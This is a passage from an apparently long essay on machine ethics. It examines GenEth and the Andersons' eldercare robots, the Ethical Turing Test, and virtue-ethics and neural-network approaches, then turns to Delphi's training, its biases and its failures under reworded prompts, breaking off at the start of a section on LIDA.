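Anderson and Anderson's (2014) program, GenEth, uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that finds a logical rule separating positive examples from negative ones. A single verdict gives both. Subtracting the worse action's values from the better action's gives a positive example, and reversing the subtraction gives a negative one. The positives are (2, 0, −2), (0, −2, 2) and (0, 4, −2). The second has the opposite signs to the table because keeping quiet was the better action in that case. The negatives are (−2, 0, 2), (0, 2, −2) and (0, −4, 2).

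The principle consists of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for every difference. One action is preferable to another if the differences between them reach all the minimums in at least one clause. With three cases, anyone can do the learning by hand:

1. Start with one clause whose minimums are as low as they can go, (−2, −4, −2). Every comparison passes, so all actions count as equally good.
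2. Raise the minimums until no negative passes. A minimum of −1 for harm keeps out (−2, 0, 2), −3 for benefit keeps out (0, −4, 2), and −1 for autonomy keeps out (0, 2, −2).
3. Check the positives. (0, −2, 2) still passes, but the autonomy minimum has also kept out (2, 0, −2) and (0, 4, −2).
4. Add a second clause, starting again from the lowest minimums, and raise them until it lets in (2, 0, −2) but no negative. A harm minimum of 1 is enough.
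5. Add a third clause for (0, 4, −2). A benefit minimum of 3 is enough.

The result is the same principle that Anderson and Anderson report for medication reminders. The robot should notify the overseer if

Δharm ≥ 1, or

Δbenefit ≥ 3, or

Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

Δ is the difference between the two actions' scores on a duty, so a positive Δharm means that notifying prevents more harm. The harmful refusal, (2, 0, −2), meets the first condition, and the large lost benefit, (0, 4, −2), meets the second. The comfort case, (0, 2, −2), meets none of the conditions. Its benefit difference is too small for the second and its autonomy difference is too low for the third, so the robot leaves the patient alone. The Andersons may not have trained GenEth on exactly these cases, but three verdicts are enough to produce the whole principle.

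The third condition makes more sense as a test for keeping quiet than as a test for notifying someone, which it allows even when hardly anything is at stake. When the robot sorts the actions, it also has to compare them in the opposite order. Keeping quiet in the comfort case then gives (0, −2, 2), which meets the third condition, so keeping quiet counts as preferable.

The principle has a gap where harms are smaller. Suppose the difference is (1, 0, −2). Notifying meets the first condition, but keeping quiet, at (−1, 0, 2), meets the third. Each action is then preferable to the other, so they tie and the robot may do either. GenEth makes its principle only as specific as the training cases require, so gaps like this remain until somebody enters a case that closes them.

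A weighted sum would also reproduce the three verdicts, for instance with weights of 3 for harm, 1.5 for benefit and 2 for autonomy. Anderson and Anderson rejected fixed weights because they had proved in earlier work that such weights cannot capture the relationships between duties in general. They also had few training examples, since ethicists have to agree on each one, and statistical methods usually need many. Another advantage of clauses is that anyone can trace them back to the cases that produced them.

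### ETHEL, Nao and the eldercare robot

The Andersons imagine a robot called ETHEL (Ethical Eldercare Robot) that works in an assisted living facility and uses a principle of this kind to sort all its possible actions. It starts the day charging in a corner because its duty to maintain itself comes first. Once it has enough power, doing good comes first, so it goes round asking residents whether they want a drink or a message delivered. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, preventing harm comes first, and ETHEL breaks off its round to find one.

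Later ETHEL reminds a man to take a medicine that would make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later, and ETHEL accepts this. By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the man will soon be in a lot of pain without it. He ignores the robot, so ETHEL explains the problem, and when he still doesn't agree, it informs a nurse. The man behaves much the same both times, and ETHEL acts differently mainly because of what the doctor has told it.

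Anderson and Anderson stress that a robot uses the principle to choose the best action at each moment, not just to rule out bad ones. The principle can therefore lead a robot to help somebody, as when ETHEL fetches a book that a resident can't reach.

The Andersons programmed the medication principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. In their 2010 *Scientific American* article, *Robot Be Good*, they say it could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail the overseer. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

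The overseer first tells the robot when the patient should take the medicine. The overseer also enters the most harm that could follow from missing it (none, some or considerable) and how many hours that harm would take to develop, then does the same for the expected benefit and the hours until the patient would lose it. The robot uses these figures to adjust its duty scores as time passes. It reminds the patient once reminding becomes preferable to waiting, and e-mails the overseer only when the patient could suffer harm or lose considerable benefit. If the overseer enters the wrong figure for harm, the robot may act too late even though it applies the principle correctly.

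All the learning happens while the designers are writing the software. The finished robot applies the principle and does not revise it, even if a patient repeatedly objects to the e-mails.

A more elaborate version followed with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, which appeared in print in 2019, describe a simulated and a physical robot that carry out the ETHEL idea on a small scale. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, set out how it reaches a decision. First it reduces its sensor data and initial input to ten perceptions, each of them true or false:

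- low battery, and fully charged;
- time for a medication reminder, reminded, and refused medication;
- no interaction, engaged, and persistent immobility;
- warned, and ignored warning.

A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, then uses these perceptions to score each of six actions on seven duties. The robot ranks the actions using a learned principle of ten clauses and carries out the top one. It can repeat this process about ten times a second, so the ranking can change as soon as a perception changes.

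In Liao and colleagues' worked example, the robot has a full battery, it is time for the medicine, and the patient has had a reminder and refused. The table lists the actions in the order the principle gives. It omits two duties, to reduce non-interaction and to prevent persistent immobility, on which every action scores 0 here.

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
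| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warn the patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Warning means telling the patient that the robot will notify an overseer if the refusal continues. It scores the same as notifying except on autonomy, where it does one degree less damage, so it comes first. Seeking another task would do more good than warning, but one clause allows a loss of up to two degrees of good in return for at least one degree less harm, provided that commitments and mobility don't suffer much. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, gives another set of scores, in which no action affects harm. Reminding comes first there and is the only action that honours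 a commitment.

The robot ranks its actions using only the ten perceptions, which allow at most 1,024 combinations. Two rooms that produce the same combination produce the same ranking, whatever else is in them. Suppose the 82-year-old woman's companion robot worked this way. She hasn't refused any medicine this morning, and none of the perceptions concerns pills on a carpet, a bruise or an empty bottle, so the robot would rank its actions as it would if they weren't there. It would respond if she sat still for too long, because the designers included immobility among the perceptions.

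The robot also took every perception as fact, a weakness that Liao and colleagues correct. In their example, it registers its battery as both low and full at the same time. They add an eleventh perception, that the battery is abnormal, and rules for reasoning about the conflict, and the robot concludes that its battery is low. The same approach could perhaps help a robot that wasn't sure whether it had heard a refusal. It couldn't help with a bruise, because the robot would have no perception of the bruise to reason about.

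They also make the robot's choices easier to explain, because it can cite the clause that ranks warning above notifying. This is roughly the kind of justification Moor wanted. But the explanation doesn't justify the scores it relies on, which come from a decision tree built on examples from the project's own ethicist.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson adapted Alan Turing's 1950 test for machine intelligence, which doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is. In their Ethical Turing Test, an ethicist and the machine respond to the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. They wrote 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: medication reminders, search and rescue, assisted driving, and whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Five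 ethicists answered them, giving 140 responses.

The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 responses, or 88 per cent. One agreed with it on every question, two disagreed three times each, one four times and one seven times. All five agreed with it on 17 of the questions, and a majority agreed on the other 11. The questions about changing a patient's mind caused the most disagreement. The Andersons remark that people are less likely to use a machine for such a sensitive decision anyway.

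These are good results for a first attempt, but the 88 per cent figure is somewhat inflated. The ethicist who agreed every time had worked on the project. Without that person's answers, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also training cases, which the principle was built to fit. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the verdicts behind the system, which matters because the method relies on consensus. Only about 11 questions tested whether the principle extends to new cases.

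The test measures moral judgement but hardly measures the ability to notice that a situation matters morally. One of the new questions was just "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit". Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the results by rewording the questions "to more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved", which would leave even less to notice.

### How much of it is bottom-up

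GenEth learns its principle without being told that a benefit difference of 3 justifies notifying the overseer and a difference of 2 does not. People supply nearly everything else. Ethicists decide which action is better in each training case, help to name the features and say how strongly each is present. The designers choose what the robot can do and perceive, and the overseer enters the facts about the medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, classify GenEth as a hybrid, which seems about right.

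The Andersons have a reply to the charge that they decide in advance what matters. GenEth starts with no features, and an ethicist adds them as new cases require them. If a feature is present in the better action, the program infers a duty to maximise it, and if it is present in the worse action, a duty to minimise it. In their assisted-driving example, the question is whether the car should take control from the driver. The first two cases involve only collisions, staying in lane and the driver's autonomy. In the third, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, so the ethicist adds the speed limit and imminent harm to people. In the fourth, there is a bale of hay ahead and another vehicle close behind, and the ethicist needs a wider range of scores to express the danger. After six cases, GenEth has five features and a principle with five clauses.

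Contradictions can also reveal a missing feature. Suppose an ethicist enters two refusals of a comfort tablet, both scored (0, 2, −2), and says the robot should keep quiet about one and notify the overseer about the other. GenEth detects the conflict, because two cases with the same scores can't have different right answers. Unless one verdict is a mistake, the cases must differ in some way that the scores omit. The ethicist remembers that she had pictured the second patient with a fresh bruise. She adds signs of injury as a feature, and the contradiction disappears.

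This is an advantage over a fixed list of rules, but the ethicist has to notice the bruise. GenEth can detect that something is missing but can't identify what. If nobody enters a case with a bruise, no contradiction arises, and the finished robot will ignore bruises. Recognising an actual bruise would still be a separate task. Anderson and Anderson also place uncertainty outside the principle. They call probability a "meta-feature", which affects the scores and so may belong in whatever part of the system supplies them. Another component would therefore have to determine whether two pale discs on the carpet are tablets or mints.

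Dancy would object that the principle doesn't let a feature count for an action in one case and against it in another. Every clause sets only minimums, so respect for autonomy, for example, can never count against an action. An ethicist who met a case where it did could divide the feature in two, as generalists recommend, for example into respect for free choices and respect for choices made under pressure. That seems workable for medicine reminders, which involve few features.

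### Does notifying anyone violate autonomy?

The medication principle assumes that telling the overseer counts against respect for the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim (2018) reject this assumption in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. It comes from a 1990 book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, where Hooker and Kim found no justification beyond the writers' expert opinion. They argue that people act on plans of the form "if these reasons apply, I will do this", and that interfering with such a plan violates a person's autonomy. A patient may prefer that the overseer not find out, but since this preference is not a plan, notification would interfere only if it had further effects, such as the loss of a privilege the patient meant to use. Even then it would be acceptable if the patient had given informed consent to the arrangement, for instance when entering the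 institution.

If Hooker and Kim are right, the comfort case changes from (0, 2, −2) to (0, 2, 0). Under the Andersons' principle that is a tie, so the robot no longer has a reason to keep quiet. The principle is unchanged, but describing one action differently undoes the verdict. GenEth could not have settled which description is right, because the ethicist supplies it.

Their definition of autonomy may be too narrow. If the companion robot tells the woman's daughter about the pills, it might not interfere with anything the woman plans to do, but the woman would still have good reason to complain. Her complaint may be about privacy rather than autonomy, but the medication principle doesn't include a duty of privacy either.

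Hooker and Kim also object to relying on ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details influenced people's intuitions, and argue that professionals do no better. Their evidence about professionals is weaker because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, it mainly concerns whether ethicists behave as they say people should. The Andersons answer that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another, and that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists disagree. But a robot can't always avoid such decisions. If ethicists disagree about whether it should notify the overseer, doing nothing has the same effect as deciding not to notify anyone.

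Another of their objections is less convincing. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison for the benefit of 10,000 shareholders, and argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this. That would follow if the system added up its scores, but GenEth's clauses don't, and a clause can set a minimum for autonomy however large the benefit.

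### One dilemma, four characters

Ramanayake and Nallur, at University College Dublin, doubt that a single pattern of behaviour would suit every care home, because people in different places expect different things from the same robot. They propose a hybrid inspired by virtue ethics, which they tested on a simulated version of the medication dilemma. A resident snoozes one reminder and acknowledges the next, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. It can report this to a care worker, record it and reset the timer, or remind her again.

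The robot has two fixed rules: obey the resident, and report her if she acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. It may break a rule only if two other parts of the system support doing so. One is a collection of cases in which a practitioner with over ten years' experience in elder care has judged whether an action would be acceptable. The robot consults the three cases most like its current situation. The other is its character, which consists of settings for how much weight it gives to the resident's autonomy and wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. A care home could change the robot's behaviour by adjusting these settings or adding to the practitioner's cases.

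The experiment tested robots with four different characters in six situations. Each situation combined a medicine of low, medium or high importance (for example, a painkiller, blood pressure tablets or insulin) with a resident who had previously missed either no doses or two. When the medicine was highly important, or was of medium importance and she had already missed two doses, all four robots alerted the care worker as soon as she broke her word. Character made no difference in those situations because the practitioner's opinion agreed with the rule.

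The robots handled the painkiller differently. When the resident had missed no earlier doses, the robot that valued autonomy and tolerated risk reminded her twice more and then just recorded the missed dose. The one that valued wellbeing alerted the care worker after she had broken her word twice. A third, which valued autonomy but avoided risk, kept reminding her rather than just recording the missed dose. Ramanayake and Nallur call this predictable but not ideal. A resident might well find endless reminders a strange way to respect her autonomy, and their scoring partly reflects this. Each follow-up lowers the autonomy score by 0.1 more than the one before, so the seventh lowers it as much as a report to the care worker does.

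Two ethicists rated each robot in each situation from 1 to 5. The 48 ratings average about 4.1, and only one is below 3. That rating went to a robot with moderate settings that repeatedly asked the resident to take a painkiller after she had missed two doses. The ethicists took the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion into account, so a high rating partly means that the robot's behaviour fit its settings. In another situation, one ethicist gave lower marks to two robots set to favour autonomy because they had followed the practitioner when their character suggested they should not.

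The settings also limit what a care home can ask for. No combination would make the robot strict about painkillers but lenient about blood pressure tablets, because a setting that favours wellbeing enough to make it strict about painkillers also rules out leniency about the tablets. Ramanayake and Nallur think a different way of representing character could fix this. They also say that the whole simulation is simplified and not intended for real use.

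Their robot can weigh the same considerations in more ways than GenEth's single principle allows, but people still choose the considerations. The robot receives the importance of the medicine as a number from 1 to 3, and the simulation assumes that it can detect quite accurately whether the resident has taken a dose. It also gives reporting her the same score as disobeying her, so Hooker and Kim's objection applies here too. A bruise could influence this robot only if its designers added bruises to the description of a case and asked the practitioner about them.

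## Networks trained on moral verdicts, from Guarini's to Delphi

GenEth's ethicists had to score each case by hand before the program could learn from it. From 2006, Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, trained small neural networks without such scores. He used short cases of killing and letting die, and gave the networks only a description of each case and a verdict, permissible or impermissible. During training, the networks learned how much weight to give each part of the description. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle took much the same approach with 1.7 million verdicts on everyday situations, and called the result Delphi.

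### Jack, Jill and eighteen phrases

Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes how Guarini's first network learned from 22 cases. One case, in which Jack kills Jill and so saves innocent lives, counts as permissible, while another, in which he kills her and makes lots of money, does not. Guarini then tried the network on 38 more cases. Wallach says it was "relatively good" at sorting them but gives no percentage. Most cases came in two versions, with Jack and Jill swapped, because an unpaired case could bias the network for or against one of the sexes. The network needed a balanced set of examples to learn that being called Jack has no moral importance.

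A later version, the Moral Case Classifier, appears in Guarini's 2013 article *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons*. It had 59 training cases and 267 test cases, all assembled from eighteen phrases: two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Each phrase has its own code, a short list of numbers. The network takes in a case one phrase at a time:

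1. It receives the code for "Jill". Its 24 hidden units process the numbers and copy the result to 24 context units, which act as a working memory.
2. It receives the code for "kills" and processes it together with what is in the memory.
3. It does the same with the remaining phrases until the case is complete.
4. A single output unit gives the verdict. Training pushes this output towards 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones.

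Guarini compared two ways of training a network to classify moral cases. In the first, the network had to withhold its verdict until it had the whole case. In the second, which he calls subcase training, it had to classify the case at every stage. It might learn, for example, that "Jill kills Jack" is impermissible, and then that the same words followed by "in self-defence" are permissible. Subcase training was always faster, and some networks could not learn without it.

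This is a promising result for a companion robot, which also gets its information in pieces. It sees the pills first and hears "Don't tell my daughter" a moment later, which may change how it should interpret the pills. But the robot would have to pick those two facts out of everything else in the living room, whereas Guarini's network received only phrases he had already chosen for their moral interest.

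### Similar cases with different verdicts

After training, the values of the network's 24 hidden units place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. To visualise this space, Guarini used a statistical method to find the fourteen dimensions along which the cases varied most, and drew each case as a cone whose position, size, direction and colours showed its values on all fourteen. The permissible and impermissible cases separated neatly along the first dimension.

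Guarini was more interested in what else the space might contain. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys. If they may disconnect themselves, she argued, then a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Guarini trained his network to distinguish the two kinds of case, classifying letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible and killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. The network placed such a killing among the impermissible cases. But Guarini found that it was closer to the permissible ones by a measure of distance that allows for the shape of each group of points.

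Nobody had told the network which cases were alike, so it learned this similarity as a by-product of learning the verdicts. A person who noticed the similarity might reconsider one of those verdicts, which is how comparisons like Thomson's change people's minds. Guarini calls this reclassification and thinks more advanced moral agents will need it. His first network could not do this, and according to Wallach, it could not deduce a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts. The later network provides information for reclassification, but a person still has to examine the space and choose how to measure distance, and Guarini admits that the best measure is not always obvious.

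The networks also bear on Dancy's particularism. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. Guarini agrees that his network contains no total standards, which are exceptionless rules that determine a verdict once the facts are known. But he thinks contributory standards describe its behaviour well. These specify only whether a feature counts for or against an action. Killing, for example, always counts against an action, but how much it counts may depend on the rest of the case, and self-defence can outweigh it. This puts Guarini between Dancy and the strict generalists. In an earlier article, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he also doubted whether Dancy's view could explain why some cases are only somewhat similar to others.

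Guarini's evidence depends heavily on which cases he used. A network can learn that a feature's moral effect reverses in some cases only if its training set includes such a case. Dancy could reasonably ask for a network trained on cases involving stolen library books before he concedes the point.

### Learning from what people do

Howard and Muntean (2017), in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, wanted a machine to learn morality from data on human behaviour. They call their theory "moral dispositional functionalism". Functionalists identify a thing by what it does, whatever it is made of, as people identify a clock by whether it tells the time. A disposition is a settled tendency to respond in a certain way. On this theory, a machine could be a moral agent if it had acquired suitable dispositions, which it could have without following rules. They contrast this with designs such as the Andersons',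 which they describe as centred on actions. They want the agent to develop something like a character, so they regard their model as a form of virtue ethics as well as an illustration of particularism.

Howard and Muntean proposed an autonomous agent with a moral character, but they built much less. Their program, written in MATLAB, combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, a family of methods that includes genetic algorithms. It learns from labelled examples, and its test problem comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's image of a lifeboat that cannot hold everyone who wants to get in. Muntean and Howard's earlier paper, *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016), describes the task as classifying actions as morally right, wrong or neutral. In the later work, they only briefly assess an extension to NEAT, a method that evolves a network's wiring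 as well as the strengths of its connections.

Data on behaviour could in principle teach a machine what to notice. A recording of Berberich and Diepold's bus ride would contain the whole scene along with the passengers' responses, though, like eye-tracking data, it would show what people do, which is not always what they should do. The lifeboat program instead receives coded situations. Part of the code flags corrupt intentions, such as saving a passenger in return for a bribe, so whoever prepared it had already recognised that bribery mattered.

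### Features from philosophy and psychology

Also in 2017, Conitzer, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues at Duke University asked, in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, how a machine could make moral decisions in many domains without a separate set of rules for each. The group, which included computer scientists, considered game theory and machine learning.

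Conitzer and colleagues' discussion of game theory includes an example of how a formal description can omit a morally relevant feature. A runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it to another track, where it will kill one other person. Many people see a great difference between letting the first person die and killing the second. A standard game tree records only the available choices and how each person fares, so it shows two symmetrical branches, in each of which one person dies and the other lives. No method of solving the game can recover the missing distinction from that tree. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one option at each decision as the passive one. This would work, but they thought of it only because they already knew about the distinction.

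Machine learning starts with a list of the features that bear on whether an action is right. For a self-driving car about to crash, these might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For allocating a donated kidney, they might include how urgently each patient needs it and how likely the patient's body is to reject it. Even in these narrow cases the list is uncertain, and Conitzer and colleagues wonder whether it should include a patient's large donations to medical research. For a general system, they would take more abstract features from moral psychology, such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and from philosophers' lists. People would then judge many dilemmas described in these terms, and a program would learn to predict their judgements. It could also estimate how wrong an action is, or how likely it is to be wrong.

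They did not build this system. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg later worked out a hybrid method in more detail in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), using kidney allocation as the test case.

Critics had already objected that a machine trained on human judgements could never be morally better than humans. Conitzer and colleagues replied that combining many people's views might remove the mistakes particular to each person, and that a program might discover principles nobody had thought of. The first reply is convincing for mistakes that people make independently, but combining views will preserve a prejudice shared by most of the people supplying the judgements.

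### Delphi and its 1.7 million verdicts

Conitzer and colleagues thought that the technology of 2017 could not yet learn from dilemmas written in ordinary language. By 2021 it could, and Delphi accepts a typed phrase without anyone having to code its features first. It answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, combine four existing collections. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the preprint that introduced Delphi, explains that crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, supplied the judgements in all four. About 1.5 million of the 1.7 million examples come from Social Chemistry, a collection on everyday social norms. The rest come from Moral Stories, a set of short narratives; a collection on social bias; and the common-sense part of ETHICS, a set of moral test questions.

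In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the journal version of the Delphi paper, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues describe how they trained the model. They started with UNICORN, a version of Google's language model T5 that had already learned to answer common-sense questions, and then trained it on the Norm Bank. Moral judgements often depend on common-sense knowledge. For example, judging a request that a child touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. The model has 11 billion parameters, compared with roughly 800 adjustable connections in Guarini's classifier.

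Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 60.2 per cent without examples in its prompt and 82.8 per cent with them. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5 per cent without them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training is not enough and that AI systems need explicit moral textbooks.

The comparison favours Delphi, because it was trained on a huge number of verdicts of exactly the kind it had to predict. A few examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points, so part of its deficit probably came from not having been shown what sort of answer the testers wanted. GPT-4 might have gained from examples too. Delphi itself reached 86.9 per cent with only 0.1 per cent of the training data, fewer than 2,000 examples. Much of what it needed seems to have come from its earlier training, and the remaining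 99.9 per cent of the Norm Bank added about six points.

Delphi's best results concern context. The table gives some of its verdicts from the journal version.

| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Throwing a ball | It's okay |
| Throwing a metal ball | It's dangerous |
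| Throwing a meat ball | It's rude |

Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations like these to test how the model handled added detail. Its verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, and by the right amount in 74.5 per cent of cases. Examples with context also seem to be better for training. A training set that mixed simple acts with acts in context produced a more accurate model than a set of simple acts seven times as large. The model also learned, without being given a rule about children, that a child's presence in the sentence can excuse killing a bear or do nothing to excuse it, which fits Dancy's view.

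### Verdicts that went wrong

The public soon found worse answers. A writer for the Carnegie Council asked about spending different amounts on Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi's answers were that $15 was reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million were okay, and $15 billion was wasteful. The science magazine Nautilus got the answer "bad" for becoming a robot but "acceptable" for becoming a cyborg. Visitors also got Delphi to produce racist and sexist statements and answers approving of genocide. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept conditions before asking anything.

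Delphi's developers acknowledged other faults. According to Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, it sometimes labelled running a red light as acceptable if the driver was in a hurry. It correctly labelled kissing someone on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and rude in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

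Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for bias more systematically. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error whenever Delphi's output contradicted a statement. The error rate was 1.3 per cent, or about 105 statements. It was highest, at about 6 per cent, for groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. When the statements said that people "should have" the right, the overall error rate fell to 0.2 per cent.

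A charitable explanation for the effect of that one word is that "have the right" can sound like a claim about how the world is, and many poor people really are unable to exercise their rights. Jiang and colleagues accordingly think the model learned people's aspirations as well as their prejudices. But a robot that relied on these verdicts would treat a poor person differently depending on how somebody phrased the question.

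### Can it do more than mimic?

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the Delphi preprint, argues that even if Delphi fitted its training data very well and handled new examples equally well, its answers would resemble the result of polling the people who supplied the data. Those people were mostly educated, white and American. There is no reason to expect the model to do more than mimic them, or to think that it has acquired a general sense of ethics.

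Jiang and colleagues concede much of this in the journal version, where they present Delphi as a description of what a particular group of people think and say that they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank. They defend the method by citing the American philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find the patterns in people's morality by collecting their judgements on many cases. They add that rules are hard for machines to apply when they conflict, as when somebody lies to protect a loved one's feelings. A bottom-up approach also leaves less room for the researchers' own values.

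The last claim is only partly convincing. The researchers chose both the four collections and the standard for what counts as a mistake, the Universal Declaration. They acknowledge that some such choices were unavoidable. Description is also hard to separate from advice in practice, because a website that answers "it's wrong" gives visitors a verdict, regardless of what the accompanying article says about Rawls.

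Rawls later argued that principles should correct people's judgements as well as the other way round, and Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of adding such corrections. First, they collected questions that the public demonstration had answered badly, many of them about race or about trading lives for benefits, and had crowdworkers judge them. Training on these judgements cut the error rate on the human rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent.

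Their second method combined Delphi with explicit rules. Given "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", the program paraphrases the sentence and splits it into parts. Delphi judges each part, rating "achieve a greater good" positive and "mass genocide" negative. Ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", supply further judgements. The program then chooses the verdict that leaves the fewest logical conflicts among all these judgements. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it brings back the top-down element that Delphi was supposed to do without.

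### Changing the words

If a model bases its verdict on the morally relevant features of a situation, rewording that leaves those features alone should not change the verdict. Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) tested large language models this way in *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*. They found a prompting method that beat human accuracy on a subset of ETHICS, one of Delphi's sources, but then showed that this accuracy meant little. They could alter existing examples so that the model reversed its answer, and on some examples larger models did worse than smaller ones. When asked to explain their reasoning, the models often gave alarming justifications of unethical actions.

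Imbue, the company where they worked, later explained that simple rewordings of ethical scenarios made GPT-3 fail systematically. People made more mistakes than the model on the same scenarios, but for different reasons, such as clicking on the wrong answer despite understanding the scenario.

People, too, can judge the same dilemma differently when it is described differently, as Conitzer and colleagues had pointed out. They wrote that a machine meant to predict human judgements would have to reproduce this effect, whereas one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid it. Albrecht and colleagues found that GPT-3's errors differed systematically from people's, so its reversals can't be excused as reproducing human ones.

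A project published by AI Safety Fundamentals (2024), which runs courses on AI risk, altered the facts in examples from Moral Stories so that the correct verdict changed, sometimes by editing only three to five words. A classifier's accuracy fell from 99.8 per cent to as low as 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Adding words that only hinted at a particular verdict lowered its accuracy to 77 per cent. This classifier was not Delphi, which did well on the bear and the meat ball, but Moral Stories supplied some 144,000 of Delphi's training examples. High accuracy on such a collection evidently does not require a model to respond to the facts that matter.

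These results come from old models. GPT-4 did much better on the rewording tests, but Imbue could not tell whether GPT-4 reasoned better or had simply received more suitable training.

### When nobody has described the act

Suppose engineers connect Delphi to the companion robot, and the robot asks for a verdict before it starts to clean. As with Kantian maxims, the verdict will depend on whether the robot describes its planned action as cleaning a carpet or as destroying someone's medicine. To choose the second description, the robot must already have connected the pills with the woman's health, and by then it has noticed the moral problem.

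All the systems in this section depend on someone having first picked out what matters morally. Guarini's phrases name a killing and its motive, Howard and Muntean's code marks the bribe, and Conitzer and colleagues would have people list the features of each dilemma. Delphi takes ordinary language, but Jiang and colleagues describe the Norm Bank as covering "morally salient situations". Its typical entry is a short phrase about one act, without irrelevant details such as curtains or a radio. Delphi's 92.8 per cent therefore measures how well it judges acts that a person had already isolated, not how well it notices what matters morally.

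One could try to avoid the problem by submitting everything the robot is about to do to Delphi. Other researchers have used Delphi in roughly this way to steer agents away from harmful actions in text-based games. This suits such games because they describe the surroundings in words and the player acts by typing short commands. In a home, another program would have to write the descriptions, and a bland description would omit the pills from Delphi's input.

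Delphi came closer to noticing in another experiment. After further training on 100 examples, it picked out hateful messages better than the other models Jiang and colleagues tried. Nobody had summarised the messages for it as "insulting a minority", so it had to find the offence in the messages themselves. But it had been trained to look for hateful messages and it received each message separately, advantages the woman's robot would not have.

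In 2023, Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues, including several of Delphi's developers, presented ClarifyDelphi, a system that asks for missing information about a situation. If told that someone lied to a friend, it might ask why. During training, the program generates different answers to a possible question and has Delphi judge the situation given each one. Its reward is higher the more those judgements diverge, because a question is most useful when the answer could change the verdict. This is a sensible way to decide what to ask, and it could help a robot that had found pills on the carpet but had no information about whether their owner had taken replacements. However, ClarifyDelphi only asks about situations that someone has already described to it.

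## LIDA: a design in which moral considerations compete for attention

Delphi could not help the companion robot until another program had singled out the pills in the living room and described what vacuuming would do to them. In 2010, Wallach, Allen and the computer scientist Stan Franklin described a design that would single out such details itself. Franklin's group at the University of Memphis was developing LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), a cognitive architecture, which is a general plan for how perception, memory, learning and action fit together in a mind or a machine. Wallach and colleagues argued that an agent could make many moral decisions with the same mechanisms it uses for any other decision, without a special moral faculty, as long as morally relevant facts can win its attention.

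### Global workspace theory

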